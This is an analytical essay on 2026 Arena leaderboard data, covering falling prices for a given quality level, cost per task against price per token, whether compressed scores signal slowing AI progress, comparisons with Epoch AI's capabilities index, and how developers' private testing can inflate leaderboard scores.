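Arena's own analysis, published in May 2026, found that the score of the best model under $0.20 per million tokens had risen from about 1,000 to about 1,440, and that its gap to the leader had shrunk from about 350 points to 60. The gap is more reliable than the 440-point rise, which compares scores from different snapshots. As the gap shrank, the leader's predicted win rate against the best cheap model fell from 88% to 59%.

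However, the gap depends heavily on the price limit. On a chart that Arena published later in 2026, the best model under $0.20 was Qwen3 30B-A3B, which scored 1,382 points, 124 behind the leader, Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.3-Flash cost $0.21 and was 31 points behind, so raising the limit by two cents would have cut the gap by three quarters.

In the same chart, price rises steeply near the top. Claude Fable 5 cost $40 per million tokens, 190 times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash, for a predicted win rate of 54% against it. If an analyst sets a score threshold in this range, an uneven shift in scores of 20 or 30 points between snapshots can change the price of supposedly equal quality by a factor of ten or more.

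At the lower thresholds from Epoch AI's study, prices have almost stopped falling. In February 2025, the cheapest model at GPT-4o's level was Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.18. On Arena's chart from over a year later, the cheapest was Qwen3 30B-A3B, at $0.16. If the price had kept falling 180-fold a year, it would have reached about a tenth of a cent by February 2026. At GPT-4's level, the cheapest model on Arena's chart was Granite 4.1 8B, at $0.09, which is more than Epoch AI's figure for October 2024. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B cost less, but it no longer counts as a match for GPT-4. Arena and Epoch AI may collect prices slightly differently, but that could hardly hide even a tenfold fall.

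Developers seem to have used later efficiency gains to sell better models at about the same price. Around $0.20 bought Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025, and in 2026 it bought GLM-5.3-Flash, which scores far higher on Arena. The quality available for 20 cents has therefore improved rapidly, even though the price of GPT-4o's quality has barely fallen over the same period.

### From price per token to cost per task

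Nearly all leading models now reason before they answer, so an analyst can't extend Epoch AI's series to the current frontier without including reasoning models, and including them makes the price per token misleading. In May 2026, Arena still used that price for its frontier, listing Claude Opus 4.7 at $20 per million tokens as the best model for coding prompts (Arena, 2026). By November, its text chart showed the median cost per task instead.

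Five Claude models in one late-November Arena snapshot show how much difference this makes. The words in brackets are settings for how long the model reasons.

| Model | Arena score | Price per million tokens | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,507 | $16 | $0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1,504 | $40 | $0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,502 | $32 | $0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,502 | $40 | $0.46 |
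| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1,501 | $20 | $0.06 |

All five models have Arena scores within six points of each other. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have the same price per token, but a typical task costs more than three times as much with Fable 5.1 at its highest setting. Opus 5.5 costs less per token than Opus 4.7 but more per task. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the price per token fell by a fifth and the cost per task fell by almost half.

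Arena has explained how it calculates cost in most detail for Agent Arena, a separate leaderboard on which models carry out longer jobs such as building a website or writing a report. Arena divides each session into tasks, which can take several turns, and calculates what each task cost. Later tasks in a session cost more because the model has to process everything that came before. Users stay longer with models they like, so a plain average would make popular models look expensive. Arena therefore counts only the first three tasks of each session.

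Some models cost more in practice than models with higher list prices. According to Arena, this can happen because a model takes more steps in each turn or because its users need more turns before they are satisfied. The range of costs is also much wider than for chat. In autumn 2026 the frontier in Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* ran from $0.01 per task for GPT-6 Luna at its lowest setting to $6.17 for Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest. Arena measures performance on these tasks with a "net improvement" score based on users' sessions, so these costs don't show the price of an Arena score.

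Cost per task is the better measure for a buyer, but there is little historical data on it. Of the 422 models in the text snapshot of 18 November, 315 lack enough cost data to appear on the chart, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Nobody can yet use cost per task to repeat Epoch AI's calculation for 2023 and 2024.

### Estimates from the cost of running benchmarks

Other researchers have dealt with the token problem by measuring the cost of running a benchmark, though none of their estimates uses Arena scores. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, reported Epoch AI's newer figure, a fall of 13-fold a year on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. They found that the cost of a given result falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggested this is because a company can charge a premium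 for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. This would also help explain why the Arena rates of 240-fold and 180-fold are so high, since they cover only the first months after GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o set their records.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The researchers multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price at the time, then estimated the trend in cost for a given result. They gave three reasons why their figure is lower than Epoch AI's from 2025: they counted the extra tokens of reasoning models, their data began in April 2024 and so missed the earliest price cuts, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. On the first point, Epoch AI had compared trends in price per token and evaluation cost in its own data and usually found them similar, but it had excluded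 reasoning models.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, so buyers who always want the best model don't see their bills fall. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in sales data. The price of 2023's best performance had dropped about 1,000-fold, but the average price customers paid per token had stayed roughly constant because many had moved to better models.

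*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the lowest estimate. It applies the methods of official price statistics to more than 3,000 models and finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, so they roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's estimate is probably lower than the 13-fold estimate partly because it covers the whole market, while Epoch AI tracks only the cheapest way to reach a given result.

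Zhu also tested how much the index depends on the measure of quality. Removing benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998) but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year. A price trend depends on how far apart models score as well as their order, so a stable Arena ranking would not guarantee a stable estimate of how fast prices fall.

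## Do flatter scores and narrower gaps on Arena mean that AI progress is slowing?

In late October 2026, nearly thirty models had Arena scores between about 1,480 and 1,528, according to LLM Reference's page *Chatbot Arena*. With a 48-point lead, the highest-scoring model gets 57% of the votes against the lowest-scoring one. Newer models didn't always score higher. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, from late September, scored 1,480, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, scored 1,485, though their margins of error overlap.

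Figures like these can suggest that progress is slowing or that no developer can stay ahead for long, but the two ideas need separate checks. Narrow gaps alone don't show how fast models are improving, because the gaps would stay the same if every developer's models gained 200 points in a year.

### How much has the frontier slowed?

Arena's own account of the trend is a steep one. In the post that released its historical data, Arena wrote that the average score of the top five models had risen from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. That compares scores from different snapshots. In the single snapshot that Arena published on 22 November 2026, the distance from GPT-4 to the leader is less than half as large:

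| Release | Model | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | about 1,300 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | about 1,486 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,503 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1,504 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,507 |
| Late September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,520 |
| Late October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,527 |

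(The first two scores are estimates from the models' neighbours in the ranking, because Arena's page gives only ranks for most older models.)

How much progress on Arena appears to have slowed depends on where the record is split. The frontier gained about 69 points a year from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, and about 44 a year from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon. But Gemini 3 Pro was itself a large jump, so starting the second period there makes the later gains look small. Splitting the record at Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led in June 2025, shrinks or removes the slowdown. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed that model at 1,451 in autumn 2025. If it would still score 1,451 today, the rate fell from 67 points a year to 56. If its score has since slipped by ten points, the two rates are equal.

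The end date matters just as much. The frontier barely moved between February and mid-September 2026, so a trend measured up to that point would have ended in a seven-month plateau. The two Gemini 4 models then added 20 points in about five weeks. These numbers make a moderate slowdown since 2025 plausible, but they don't establish one.

### Measures that sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the benchmark index mentioned earlier, shows no plateau in 2026. Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It fitted the line to data up to 1 September 2026. Epoch AI's *Models* page lists an OpenAI model from two days later at 166, slightly above the line.

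Arena can show almost no gain between two models when the ECI shows a large one. Claude Fable 5 came out four months after Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 7.5 points higher on the ECI, but only one point higher on Arena. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If that still holds, Fable 5 can handle tasks almost three times as long as Opus 4.6 can.

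The rankings differ too. OpenAI has six of the top ten places in Epoch AI's list and none of the top 15 on Arena. GPT-4.5, a large non-reasoning model from early 2025, ranks 96th on Arena, above GPT-5 (High) at 113th and o3 at 119th, although its ECI score of 138 is lower than GPT-5 (High)'s 150 and o3's 147.

The ECI is independent of Arena. Epoch AI builds it from 59 benchmarks and, according to its documentation, left out Elo-type ratings because each result must be on a scale from 0 to 1. But most of the benchmarks test mathematics, programming, science, knowledge or agent tasks, and very few test writing or ordinary conversation.

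Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested more formally for a speed-up on four measures, which did not include Arena. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each measure's data and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. For the ECI, the METR time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for models without reasoning and another, two to three times as steep, for models with it. A single straight line fitted best for the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

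Epoch AI pointed out that the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically. Automatic checking makes it easy to train models by reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check, so Arena's flatter curve could accurately reflect slower progress in everyday chat.

### Why a chat vote can miss large gains

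Arena scores have no maximum, but they can still become very hard to raise. Suppose that the current leader already answers 90% of prompts so well that voters can't choose between it and a newcomer, and that the newcomer wins nine out of ten votes on the rest. Its expected share of the points is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 54%,

which is a lead of only 28 points. Even a newcomer that won every one of the hard prompts would lead by just 35. If voters could recognise the better answer to a hard prompt only 60% of the time, the lead would be 7 points.

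The calculation combines two explanations, that prompts are easy and that voters can't check hard answers. Some evidence counts against the first. If users were finding less to complain about, they should call both answers bad less often, but Chen and colleagues found that they did so more often for unchanged pairs of models up to August 2024. Harder subjects also don't reliably widen the gaps between models' scores. On prompts about software and IT, the top six models on Arena were within 11 points of each other in November 2026, compared with 23 points on all prompts.

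What voters get to see seems to matter more. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's leaderboards on a Chinese technology site, includes two leaderboards for code. In early September, the top 30 models for coding prompts in chat were within 32 points of each other, while the top ten on the web development leaderboard, where voters can try out the finished page, spanned 172 points. Voters can notice a broken page even if they could never find the bug by reading the code. The two leaderboards also have different tasks, so this isn't a clean test of how much voters' ability to check answers matters.

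The web development leaderboard has also moved much faster than the chat leaderboard. In July 2026, IT之家 reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had reached the top in web development and entered the top ten in chat. By late November, it had fallen to 22nd on both, according to IT之家. It was 39 points behind the leader in chat and 165 behind in web development, which means the leader would win 56% of votes against it in chat and 72% in web development.

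The two OpenAI models from the start of this section are another example. Chat voters rated GPT-6.1 Sol no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the newer model was far better at building websites. GPT-5.6 Sol was outside the top ten in web development in early September, so it scored no more than 1,625. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1,743 in November. Most models that appear in both snapshots lost points, so a change of scale can't explain the rise.

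Models that users can run with or without reasoning allow a more direct test. Epoch AI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an ECI of 138 without reasoning and 142 with it, a difference equal to about four months of progress at the recent rate. On Arena in November 2026, the version without reasoning ranked 81st and the version with it ranked 76th. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the version set to reason at length was only 7 points ahead of the standard one, a win rate of 51%. Reasoning drove much of the recent progress on benchmarks, so it is not surprising that Arena scores reflected less of that progress.

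### Arena's harder tests

Arena has responded by collecting harder prompts and opening new leaderboards. One category contains only expert prompts, and in its ranking of 5 November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning was 39 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A few weeks earlier, it had been 6 points behind in the ranking for all prompts. The size of the expert lead is very uncertain, because Claude's expert score came from only 562 votes and had a margin of error of 26 points either way.

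The larger change is that Arena has begun to judge how models perform whole tasks instead of single answers. It opened Agent Arena in June 2026, followed by a leaderboard for complete web applications in July and an index of agents' reliability in October. According to Arena, Agent Arena ranks models partly by what users do, such as whether they download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to ask again.

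Agent Arena separates the best models much more clearly than chat does. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a net improvement of 27.4%, compared with 19.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.1% for the 30th-ranked model. In chat, Fable 5.2 ranked seventh or eighth, 24 or 25 points behind the leader.

Agent Arena doesn't yet show a long trend, partly because Arena keeps refining how it defines its signals. Until 30 September, for example, the "steerability" signal measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that got everything right the first time got no credit. Arena noticed that the newest models needed fewer corrections but the score didn't reflect this, so it changed the calculation.

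### What a narrower gap means

Stanford University's AI Index 2025 reported that the top model's lead over the tenth-ranked model on Arena had fallen from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year. A percentage of an Arena score has no fixed meaning because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. For example, a score of 1,325 is 5.4% below 1,400. If 1,000 were subtracted from both, the scores would be 325 and 400 and the gap would be 19%, but the leader's predicted win rate would still be 61%.

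The chat gap between first and tenth did narrow. If the leader had about 1,250 points at the start of that year, a gap of 11.9% was about 149 points, which corresponds to a 70% win rate for the leader. By 22 November 2026 the gap was 26 points, a win rate of 54%. In web development, however, it was 81 points, slightly wider than the AI Index's later figure for chat.

The gap between first and tenth is also a poor measure of competition between companies. In November 2026, six of the top ten chat models were Anthropic's, including three versions of Claude Fable 5. Three were Google's and one was Meta's. When developers list more versions of each model, near-copies take up more of the top ten and the gap shrinks, even if no competitor has caught up.

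There is better evidence that leads don't last. When Claude 3 passed GPT-4 on Arena in March 2024, Willison noted in *The king is dead* (2024) that other companies had taken a year to catch up. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 also led the ECI for about a year, and that no later model has led it for much more than three months. The ECI doesn't use votes, so compressed Arena scores can't be the only reason the lead changes so quickly.

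### Open-weight and Chinese models

The investor Tunguz (2026) charted the best open-weight and closed models on Arena and saw a repeating cycle in which closed models pull ahead and open ones catch up. He dated the closed models' latest jump to GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5, but Arena's November snapshot doesn't support that dating. In it, GPT-5.2 (High) ranks 108th, below GPT-4.5, and Fable 5 is level with a model released four months earlier.

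The time since a closed model first reached the same level is more informative, but it is hard to measure when the curve is flat. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 with an ECI of 157.3. GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level on 5 March, so the lag was a little over four months. On Arena, Kimi K3 has 1,488 points, and the first closed model above that was Claude Opus 4.6, five months earlier. But Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, is about two points below Kimi K3. If its score were three points higher, the lag would be eight months.

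Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months and about 7 ECI points, in data that seem to end in late 2025. The two figures don't match well, since the frontier would need six months to gain 7 points at its recent rate. A lag in months is therefore a rough figure even on the ECI.

The gap between Chinese and American models depends on the task, and someone who looked only at chat would conclude that Chinese developers had nearly caught up. In late November, the best Chinese model was 39 points behind the leader in chat and 73 points behind in web development, where Alibaba's new Qwen4 Max was ninth. On Agent Arena, Qwen4 Max was 18th, with a net improvement of 7.3% against the leader's 27.4%.

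### Can the frontier rise without progress?

Arena scores can also rise when models have not improved, because developers can test several versions in private and publish the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al.) reported that Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and their measured scores differed only by chance. The highest of the 27 scores would be, on average, about two standard deviations above the true value. A new model with around 4,000 votes has a margin of about ±10 points, or a standard deviation of about 5, so the best version would seem about 10 points better than it is. That is trivial compared with the 227 points gained since GPT-4, but a quarter of the gain since Gemini 3 Pro.

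Arena replied to Singh and colleagues that every developer is free to submit more models, and that it isn't unfair to the others if one company does. This doesn't answer the statistical point, but new votes after release can move a lucky score back towards its true value. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader in November 2026, had not yet had that check. Its vote count fell from 4,403 in late October to 4,262 in late November, presumably because Arena had filtered some out and added few or none. Gemini 4 Argon's score of 1,520, based on more than 27,000 votes, is a safer estimate of the frontier.

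If the versions of a model really differ, luck is the smaller part of the problem. Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had tuned to please voters, reached second place in April 2025. The public version now ranks 260th, below GPT-4o from May 2024. After the dispute, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, added the public version to the leaderboard and tightened its rules.

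Selection changes the trend only if its effect grows or shrinks over time. If every record-setting model got the same 10-point boost, the frontier would be 10 points too high throughout, but its slope would be correct. Private testing that increased each year would hide a slowdown, while a decline in testing would make progress appear to slow. Some developers may have cut back after 2025. In a podcast interview in spring 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that "we're going to index primarily on the products". If Meta and other companies stopped tuning their models for Arena votes, scores would have flattened somewhat even if the models kept improving at the same rate.
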